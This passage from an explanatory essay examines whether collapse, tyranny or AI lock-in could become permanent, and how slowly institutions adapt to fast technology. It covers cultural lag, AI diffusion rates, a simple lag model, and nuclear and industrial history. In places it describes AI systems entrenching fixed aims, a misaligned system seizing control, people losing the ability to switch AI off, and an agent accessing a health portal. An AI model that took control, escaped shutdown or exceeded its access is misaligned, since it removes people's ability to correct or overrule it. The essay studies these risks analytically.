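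But Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be so benign. People now depend on industrial supply chains, few can grow their own food, and states own nuclear weapons. His history supports the view that the fall of a state need not be a catastrophe for its people, but it gives little reason to expect people in modern cities to survive one as easily as farmers once did.

### What has ended oppressive regimes?

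Survivors in a bad but stable order already have technology and food, but they need a way to change their rulers or institutions. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed the state's control over life in China after Mao Zedong died.

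Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes face a dilemma. If they close themselves off, they fall behind richer and better-armed rivals, but if they open up enough to compete, their future leaders see how other countries live and may stop believing in the system. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. A newer edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds resistance to its list of typical causes of collapse, alongside war and failed succession.

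Technology could weaken each of these ways out:

| What can end a regime | What could remove it | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and successors change course | Much longer lives, or AI that carries on a ruler's aims | Disputes among the ruler's allies |
| People revolt or officials refuse orders | Surveillance, lie detection and automated forces | Encrypted messages and other tools for organising |
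| Outside rivals win a war or set an example | A world government or overwhelming military power | Any independent state that can defend itself |
| The economy fails | AI that produces wealth without willing workers | Dependence on foreign technology or trade |

Some history casts doubt on Caplan's account. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions from father to son and despite the contrast with rich, democratic South Korea next door. But one of Caplan's readers points out that dictators often use foreign enemies to justify their power, and a world government would have none. Another reader cites ancient Egypt as evidence that a state under little outside pressure can last for thousands of years.

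Writing for Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He says this figure involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours describes it as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and objects that the true risk is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. Both could be right, since a regime could last a thousand years without being permanent.

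To make a regime permanent, rulers would have to close every way out almost perfectly and keep them closed. Suppose the four ways out in the table together give a regime a 25% chance of ending in any decade. It would then last 40 years on average. If technology closed three of them completely and left only a 1% chance of revolt per decade, the average would rise to 1,000 years. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its total chance of ending would have to fall to about 0.0007% per decade.

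Ord's test is less demanding, because the regime could end and still meet it if the damage left humanity unlikely to recover. A thousand-year tyranny could therefore be existential if it destroyed most records and exhausted the fuels that are easiest to extract, but probably not if it left behind cities, libraries and a population eager for reform.

### Could AI lock an order in?

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs so self-protecting that later generations cannot change it. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make this technically feasible for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument can be divided into three steps:

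1. Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's values in many places and repair any copy that becomes corrupted. The description could even include entire AI systems.
2. These systems can apply the values to new cases. If one of them begins to drift, the institution can restart it from an earlier copy or let other systems overrule it.
3. If the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, AI systems can also defend it against rebellion and natural disasters. It no longer needs loyal human successors, soldiers or officials.

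An institution run by exact copies of an AI system would remove the problem of succession more completely than a longer life could. Each copy would start with the same aims, whereas a ruler who lived for 500 years might still change his mind or lose his allies. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that AGI would make such an institution possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

One objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI system a precise set of values, which is part of the alignment problem. Unless this is solved, rulers could not reliably use AI to preserve their aims. This is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned system that gained control might preserve its own aims instead.

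Another objection is that fixed values become hard to apply as the world changes. Letting AI systems reinterpret the values risks gradual drift, but forbidding it may cause the institution to respond badly to something its founders never imagined. However, the institution could make bad decisions and still be stable. If restarted copies of its AI systems kept giving the same foolish answer and nobody could overrule them, the institution would last until the mistake destroyed it.

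The most important practical obstacle is gaining dominance in the first place. Before the order is secure, its founders have to defeat or persuade rival states, companies and members of their own organisation. They might also disagree about which values to preserve. Opponents therefore have a chance to stop them, but perhaps only one. After that, recovery would depend on a technical failure or an outside force strong enough to defeat the institution.

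Gradual disempowerment could become just as hard to reverse, even if no ruler chose it. The history of dictators then helps less, because there may be nobody to outlive or overthrow. A better test is whether people could still switch the AI systems off and run essential services without them.

### What the historical evidence leaves out

Every collapse that historians have studied was regional. When the Greek palaces fell, the Phoenicians still had cities and ships, and survivors of other collapses could often move, trade or copy their neighbours. The many regional recoveries show that people can rebuild, but we cannot use them to estimate how often people would succeed without outside help, after all the world's complex societies had failed together.

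Survivorship also biases the historical record. The same kind of disaster might have a 1% chance of causing human extinction in one world and a 90% chance in another. Historians looking back on it in either world would find an unbroken record of human survival, because only a population that survived can have historians. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

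People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose we start by thinking the two worlds are equally likely. If we treat our survival as an ordinary observation, the probability that we live in the safer world rises to 91%. The probability stays at 50% if we treat our survival as guaranteed, because otherwise we would not be here to ask.

The problem that a disaster may leave no one to record it is greatest for extinction. It hardly affects evidence about regional collapses, because people elsewhere could live to record even a total failure. People could also observe permanent stagnation or tyranny, since they would still exist under both. For extinction risks, researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying near misses, smaller disasters and the extinction of other species.

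We cannot tell from past totalitarian regimes how often such a regime would last a thousand years. There have been only a few, all of them began in the last century or so, and none had AI that could replace its police and officials.

### A checklist for permanence

The checklist below sorts a case by the hardest obstacles to recovery. A collapse counts as permanent if even one answer is in the "permanent" column, because survivors need all three conditions to rebuild. A bad but stable order counts as permanent only if all three answers are in that column, because one reliable way out will eventually end it. If mixed answers don't settle the matter, the case is uncertain.

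| Question | Recoverable | Uncertain | Permanent | Finding that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collapse:** who survives? | Hundreds of thousands or more, across several regions | Tens of thousands, or everyone in one region | Nobody, or too few to sustain a population | Evidence that one cause could, or could not, kill widely separated groups |
| **Collapse:** can they rebuild? | Food, knowledge, tools and energy are available | One is missing and the substitutes are untested | One is missing everywhere and has no substitute | A successful or failed test of a substitute, such as industry without coal |
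| **Collapse:** does the danger return? | It stops when modern systems stop | Survivors may recreate it before they can control it | It keeps destroying each attempt to rebuild | Evidence about whether it can persist without people |
| **Stable order:** can its aims change? | Human successors can choose a new course | Rulers live much longer or screen their successors closely | AI systems preserve the same aims indefinitely | Tests of whether those aims survive copying and updates |
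| **Stable order:** can outsiders end it? | Strong independent rivals exist | One group dominates but does not control everyone | No rival exists or could arise | The growth or defeat of an independent power |
| **Stable order:** can insiders end it? | Rulers need workers, soldiers and officials | They need only a few specialists | They need nobody, and nobody can switch the systems off | A test of whether people can still refuse, shut down or replace the systems |

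On this checklist, Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 looks recoverable if its wars leave large populations alive in several regions, since the cyberattacks and deepfakes would stop when the power failed. The damage would be permanent if an engineered disease persisted in animals and killed the people in each new settlement. A global dictatorship that still relied on human soldiers would be recoverable too, though perhaps only after generations of suffering. Gradual disempowerment is uncertain until we know whether people could still take back control. A failed attempt to switch off the systems would be much stronger evidence of permanence than any rise in AI's share of the economy.

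## Comparing the speed of change with the speed of adaptation

Whether damage becomes permanent depends partly on how quickly people respond to it. The *adaptation lag* is the time from when a harmful capability appears until institutions respond to it effectively.

### Why institutions fall behind

In the 1920s, the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of *cultural lag*. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and policies people use to adjust to it, which he called adaptive culture. Material culture usually changes first, and the two fit badly until adaptive culture catches up.

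His most detailed example is workplace injuries in the United States. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been negligent. Machines made accidents common, but the courts let employers avoid paying if the injury came from an ordinary risk of the job, if the worker had been partly careless, or if a fellow worker was at fault. Even after New York reformed its law, insurers there paid for only about one in eight reported injuries. Workmen's compensation laws finally gave injured workers almost automatic payments without a lawsuit.

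Ogburn thought the United States needed workers' compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870, when industry had grown large enough to injure many people. Most industrial states did not have them until about 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century. He estimated that 300,000 men would have died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910 if the accident rate of 1913 had applied throughout. Earlier laws would have supported many of their families. They would probably also have prevented some of the deaths, because an employer who has to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

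American states adopted workers' compensation laws quickly once they started. Five had laws in force at the beginning of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them ten years later. But Germany had passed its own law in the 1880s, so a remedy had already existed during about thirty years of American delay.

Ogburn suggested that such delays occur partly because people grow attached to familiar customs, and partly because an old rule may still suit other parts of life. For example, individualism seemed to work well in business and education, which made it harder to give up in government. He also expected lags to accumulate, because new inventions arrive before society has adjusted to earlier ones.

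*Cultural lag* was popular until the 1950s, although critics called it subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. Ogburn's example supports their criticism, because his starting date could move by twenty years, and someone who thought workers should bear the risks of their jobs would deny that there was any lag. To measure a lag, we first have to say which harm the response should have reduced.

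In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the 2018 blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause.

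An established technology is difficult to control partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology build up around it. For cars, these would include manufacturers, oil companies and people who had bought houses far from work.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) point out that people cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with his ways of escaping it. Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct. A country could keep several technical options open, for instance, or build many small power stations instead of a few huge ones. If people can influence how hard a technology will be to change, the dilemma does not prove that control must come too late.

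Regulators have a closely related difficulty called the *pacing problem*. Technology develops faster than law, so some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. An article first published in The Bridge (2018), an online magazine, cites Larry Downes's "law of disruption", which holds that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap but need different remedies. A faster legislature would help with the pacing problem, but not in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when nobody knows what to legislate about.

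*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) denies that technology can outpace our ability to adapt. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how quickly it adopts new technologies. This is often true of individual adopters. A hospital that cannot work out how to use a new system will probably not adopt it. But a technology may harm people who had no part in adopting it. American factory owners learned to use their machines decades before the law caught up with the injuries those machines caused.

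### How long past adaptation took

| Change | Starting point | Response or result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents in the United States | Many accidents by 1850–70 | Compensation laws in most industrial states by about 1915 | About 50 years |
| Electric power in factories | Edison's first central power station, 1882 | Large productivity gains in the early 1920s | About 40 years |
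| Wages in industrial Britain | Rapid industrial growth from about 1780 | Wages keep up with output from about 1840 | About 60 years |
| Car safety in the United States | Ford's Model T, 1908 | First comprehensive federal safety law, 1966 | 58 years |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show that institutions usually need half a century to adapt. The electrification figure, from the economic historian Paul David, measures *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his work, factory owners gained little from electricity at first, and the large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Slow diffusion delayed the benefits, but it would also have delayed any harms, so it can give institutions more time to adapt. A long lag in adaptation,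 by contrast, leaves people exposed to harm.

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calls the wage stagnation of early industrial Britain *Engels' Pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Most people who started work in 1780 would not have lived to see wages catch up.

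But it is unclear how much of the pause was due to institutional failure. Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital, which increased profits, and that investing those profits eventually allowed wages to grow. In his model, wages could have recovered without the effective Factory Act that Parliament passed in 1833 or the secure legal status it gave trade unions in 1871. The economic historian Gregory Clark has found that wages began to rise earlier than Allen's figures suggest.

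Car safety is a better example of institutions responding, but even here the 58 years can mislead. US federal figures show about 24 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921 and 5.5 in 1966. The risk per mile had fallen by more than three-quarters before Congress acted, as drivers gained experience and governments introduced licences, traffic lights and better roads. Total deaths still rose from about 13,000 to about 51,000 a year because people drove much more.

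Attitudes also had to change before the law could. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people in the early decades of motoring did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Changing car design was not enough either. Federal rules required manufacturers to fit seat belts in new cars from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984.

These cases are well known partly because the response was so slow. Other responses have taken only weeks. American regulators approved new circuit breakers for individual shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash of 2010. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits 22 days later.

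In both cases the harm was obvious, and a regulator already had the power to act. Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar contrast to explain why regulators have been slower with social media. It is fairly easy to tell whether a vehicle caused an injury, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the kind of harm may affect how long regulators take to act as much as the speed of the technology does.

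### Does diffusion leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect society gradually even if the technology improves very quickly. They distinguish three stages: researchers invent new methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. The last stage depends on habits, training, laws and organisations, so they expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity.

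Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it relied on doctors who had recognised the sepsis before it did. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

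They also argue that headline figures exaggerate how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years, but a computer was expensive and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

This comparison has several problems. AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, so smartphone apps or social media might be better precedents, and those spread within years. A survey of adults also misses AI that runs inside a company's software without anyone opening a chatbot. Most importantly, slow early adoption does not show that adoption will stay slow.

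Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to intervene in time. Writing in 2025, they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences. Programming may since have become one. Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company is describing its own product, and few employers are as eager to use AI or as able to adapt it. But the report suggests that diffusion can take little more than a year where the users are experts and nothing prevents them from changing how they work.

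William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a much faster change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Their reasoning starts with the amount of research that people and AI systems can do:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI researchers each year.
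3. AI contributes little to total research effort while it is much less capable than people. Once it can do as much research as all human researchers combined, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or almost ten million times over ten years.

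One objection is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments, which AI cannot speed up as easily as thinking. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not, and that AI could design better experiments and get more out of existing data. They allow for these bottlenecks by raising the required increase from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below their conservative projection. The allowance is a guess, though, and the projection assumes that AI will match human researchers and then keep improving.

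MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster progress would make decisions harder because people would still think, learn and negotiate at about the same speed. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

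The same arithmetic applies to laws. Compensation for industrial accidents arrived about fifty years late. If technology changed ten times as fast, as much would change in five years as in those fifty, so a law that came five years late would be just as far behind. Institutions would have to become ten times faster to avoid falling further behind than they did then.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over research so suddenly, but they say their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because they expect the benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. Whether the speed of improvement or the speed of deployment matters depends on how many people have to use a technology before it does serious harm. Gradual disempowerment requires companies and governments everywhere to adopt AI, so the speed of deployment limits it, whereas a terrorist who uses AI to design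 a virus needs only one capable system. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, the spread of AI causes the long decline in trust and employment, but the cyberattack that sets off the collapse requires only a few capable attackers.

Slow diffusion may make attacks more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor count partly on defenders using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. But a hacker can start using a new system on the day it appears, while a hospital may first have to buy it, test it and train its staff. The organisational habits that delay the harms of adoption would then also delay the defence.

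### The speeds in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so METR has had difficulty keeping its tests up to date with AI progress.

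In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 89 days for the period since 2024, but a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent systems by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time.

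Companies are adopting AI much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey were using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would double in about 28 months. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to write the occasional email the same as one that has automated most of its work, so it does not measure how much firms depend on AI.

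The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose AI systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for many high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

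By then, between six and a half and seven and a half years will have passed since the proposal. The Act's bans on certain uses came sooner and have applied since February 2025. The time since the proposal is also an imperfect measure of how long adaptation took, because some of the harms existed before the Commission's proposal and others had not yet appeared when it was made.

Regulators also need to find out that something has gone wrong before they can respond. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer) accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There were delays in detecting and reporting the access. Such delays are part of the adaptation lag, and writing laws faster would not shorten them.

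### A simple model of the lag

Suppose some quantity, such as AI capability or the number of firms using AI, doubles every *d* months. Institutions respond to the amount they see today, but their response takes effect only after *L* months. By then the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d), so the response covers 1 ÷ 2^(L/d) of the new amount. The rest is unanswered:

share not yet answered = 1 − 2^(−L/d)

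A response that takes three years leaves 99.8% of the quantity unanswered if it doubles every four months. If it doubles every 28 months, as firm adoption does at the Census rate, the same response leaves about 59% unanswered. Other lags give these results:

| Time to respond | Doubles every 4 months (recent capability) | Doubles every 7 months (earlier capability) | Doubles every 28 months (firm adoption) |
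|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65% | 45% | 14% |
| 12 months | 88% | 70% | 26% |
| 36 months | 99.8% | 97% | 59% |
| 80 months | Over 99.99% | 99.96% | 86% |

The last row is roughly the time from the European Commission's proposal to the first of the postponed high-risk duties. Institutions that take one doubling time to respond leave exactly half of the quantity unanswered. To leave no more than half, they would need to respond to capability within four months, but they could take more than two years to respond to adoption.

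Both sides of the dispute can find support in these numbers. People who think capability is what matters will conclude that ordinary lawmaking is hopelessly slow, while those who focus on diffusion will conclude that institutions are behind but could catch up by responding somewhat faster. We can't tell from the model which side is right, and it leaves out several factors that affect the answer.

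AI adoption has a ceiling, so the comparison is wrong to assume that growth never stops. At the Census rate, 44% of firms would be using AI in November 2028 and 88% in March 2031. The figure would pass 100% later that year, so growth has to slow down, and once it does, institutions can catch up. If adoption stopped at 88% in March 2031, a response that took three years would cover all of it by March 2034.

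Harm also does not necessarily increase in proportion to capability. A system that can complete an eight-hour programming task might be no more dangerous than one that can complete a four-hour task, or it might be the first that can carry out a particular kind of attack. The 99.8% therefore does not mean that institutions would fail to prevent 99.8% of the damage.

Another assumption is that each response covers only the technology that existed when work on it began, but many laws are more general. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes a letter by hand or uses AI to send a million messages. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a hurried response may be the greater danger, because it could sacrifice the generality and durability that make existing law useful. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulation in most high-risk sectors applies whether or not a company uses AI. Aviation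 regulators, for example, have held AI to the existing safety standards.

A new technology can make it unclear whether or how an existing law applies, as the legal scholars Crootof and Ard explain. Courts may need years to decide. Legislators can try to avoid this uncertainty by writing laws that do not mention any particular technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argues that such wording may deal fairly with the technologies of its time but does not work reliably as technology changes, so the legal system has to keep adjusting.

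Even a law that clearly applies needs people to enforce it. If AI doubles the number of frauds and the police can investigate only as many as before, the share they investigate falls by half.

A response can also change the speed of adoption, which is fixed in the model. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for the American drone industry. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the resulting certainty with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Regulation that makes a technology safer may also help it spread faster.

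Finally, AI may help institutions respond faster. Suppose a law takes 36 months, with 12 for research and drafting and 24 for consultation, votes and preparation. If AI cut research and drafting to one month, the law would take 25 months. The unanswered share would drop from 59% to 46% for firm adoption, but only from 99.8% to 98.7% for capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to improve decisions significantly, but they think the speed of human thought and the fixed schedules of institutions will still slow decisions. For example, the public would still need time to write comments on a proposed law, even if an AI system could summarise 10,000 of them in a minute.

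### How late is too late?

Institutions can lag far behind a technology without risking an existential catastrophe. American law was about fifty years late in compensating injured workers. Hundreds of thousands of people may have died in industrial accidents in the meantime, but the country could still pass the laws when it decided to. A lag is an existential threat only if it lasts longer than the time people have before the damage becomes irreversible.

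In the earlier model of a society losing its capacity to respond, reform still worked if it came eleven years after the crisis, but not if it came after twelve. A three-year lag would therefore have been short enough, even if the technology doubled nine times while people prepared the reform. The same lag would be far too long for an engineered virus that spreads around the world in a few weeks.

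The time available to prevent gradual disempowerment is much harder to estimate. If lawmakers had begun work in July 2026 on rules that took three years, about 54% of American firms would be using AI when the rules took effect, assuming the Census rate continued. That would probably be early enough if most of those firms could still manage without AI. If the rules took as long as the European Union's high-risk duties, they would take effect in 2033, after adoption had levelled off and perhaps after many firms had lost the staff who knew how to do the work. The most important factor is how long people keep the ability to change course, which neither METR's tests nor the Census survey measures.

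## Deciding how much is due to the technology and how much to institutions

When a response comes too late, we can blame the technology for moving too fast or the institutions for moving too slowly. People who blame the institutions rely on something like this argument:

1. The same technology does very different amounts of harm under different institutions.
2. For most harmful technologies, people could have found a workable adaptation in time.
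3. They often adopt it late or not at all, because the people who would have to pay for it gain too little from it.
4. So failure to adapt, more than the technology itself, is the main route to serious harm.

Even if the first three claims are true, the fourth may not hold for existential catastrophes. Suppose good institutions could manage 99 of 100 dangerous technologies, but the other one would kill everyone whatever institutions did. Failure to adapt could then explain nearly every technological disaster in history, but not human extinction.

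### Spinning machines and power looms

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the British cotton industry to defend a version of the first premise. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300. Some spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people could do at home on handlooms. Many former spinners became weavers.

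Then factory owners began to install power looms. Handloom weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Factory workers' real wages fell by about 10% over the same period and hardly rose until about 1850, although the owners of successful factories made huge profits.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the falling demand for labour and the harsh factory conditions "were choices". Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. The government stopped workers from bargaining together but let factory owners agree not to hire anyone who had left a local rival. In 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Workers gained a larger share of the benefits after about 1850, when more of them could vote and trade unions had more bargaining power.

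However, technology changed over the same period. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, which raised the demand for labour, so we cannot credit the improvement to institutions alone. Comparing the spinning machines with the power loom is more informative. Workers had very little political power when either machine arrived, yet most displaced spinners found other work while the weavers became poor. Since the institutions were similar, the difference came mainly from the technology and the jobs available around it.

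The power loom may not explain the whole fall in earnings either. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, only about 11,000 people wove in factories in 1820, compared with 240,000 on handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, so competition among them probably lowered their pay too.

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that institutions influence which technologies people develop. Employers who can easily replace or closely watch their workers have less reason to buy machines that make those workers more valuable. Companies could use AI mostly to automate jobs and monitor employees, or to give employees better information for solving problems. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, a technology's harmful features may partly result from earlier institutional choices.

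### Why safeguards come late

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains why people delay in a 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. More autonomous AI systems and easier ways to design viruses add to A, while alignment research and disease monitoring add to D. Societies could slow the growth of A or speed up the growth of D, but Leigh identifies five reasons why they do too little of both:

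- Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival are not yet born, so they cannot vote for safeguards or pay for them.
- One country's precautions protect every other country, so each government can hope that the others will pay.
- Companies and states profit from new capabilities, but much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals and to later generations.
- Nobody has a long record of extinctions from which to calculate the risk, as insurers do for house fires. Governments may therefore underestimate it.
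- Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, because voters never see it happen.

Suppose a safer laboratory costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten countries. The total benefit is 30, but a country that paid the full cost would lose 7. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay 1 for a net gain of 2. The safeguard is worth having, but the countries lack an institution that can collect the money.

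Leigh's list explains why people may invest too little, but it does not show that they always will. His fourth reason could also lead them to invest too much, since a government that cannot measure a risk may overestimate it. Most of the five reasons also applied to the damaged ozone layer, yet governments acted to protect it.

Leigh supports the second premise with an example from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. Norse settlers in Greenland depended on cattle and hay as the climate cooled, while the nearby Inuit lived by hunting and fishing. The Inuit survived, and the Norse settlement disappeared. This suggests that a workable adaptation existed and the Norse did not adopt it. But archaeologists who analysed Norse bones found that the settlers came to eat far more food from the sea, so they seem to have adapted a good deal and still failed. The Inuit also had boats, tools and skills that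 their ancestors had developed over centuries, so an adaptation that works for one society may not be available to its neighbour in time.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear fission produced both a weapon and a source of electricity, and institutions have dealt with the two very differently.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research that might lead to a bomb. Twelve years later, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear weapons. Many of the scientists who had built the weapons wanted them put under international control, but governments did not agree on it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

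Institutions reduced the danger of nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs fell, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could also hide enough missiles, especially on submarines, to retaliate after a surprise attack, which gave each side less reason to strike first. But Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that the superpowers could have reduced the risk much further by giving up most of their weapons. He estimates that this would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

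Luck helped too. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive and difficult to make. The treaties would have had much less chance of working without this physical constraint. Historians have also found many Cold War accidents and misunderstandings that might have led to war, though they disagree about how close the world came.

Bostrom gives another example of luck. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation could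 have killed everyone.

Nuclear power has been easier to manage. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency three years later. Much of the later improvement followed accidents. Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies created an organisation to inspect one another's plants. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed within months to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They did not adopt a general treaty on nuclear power station safety until 1994, forty years after the first station opened.

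The 2011 tsunami in Japan is unusually good evidence for the first premise, because it struck two power stations that used the same general type of reactor. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely. The main reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood only about 10 metres above sea level. Water flooded the backup generators there, and three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission later called the accident man-made and criticised the close relationship between the regulator and the industry. The wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea, which was lucky for people living near Fukushima.

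Both plants had the same national regulator, so the difference between them came largely from their owners' decisions. Institutions here can include a company with a careful engineering department, as well as a law or a treaty.

But nuclear weapons and nuclear power also differ in how much their owners gain from caution and how much harm a first mistake can do, so the contrast between them does not show simply that one set of institutions was better. The owner of a power station loses money when it melts down, so safety is partly in the owner's interest, while a government that threatens its rivals with nuclear weapons hopes to gain from the danger it creates. After Chernobyl, engineers in other countries could study what went wrong, but an all-out nuclear war might leave nobody able to use the lessons.

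### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. By 1976, the evidence was strong enough for the United States to ban CFCs in spray cans after 1978. Substitutes were already available for that use, according to the American Institute of Physics. But other uses grew, and world production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990.

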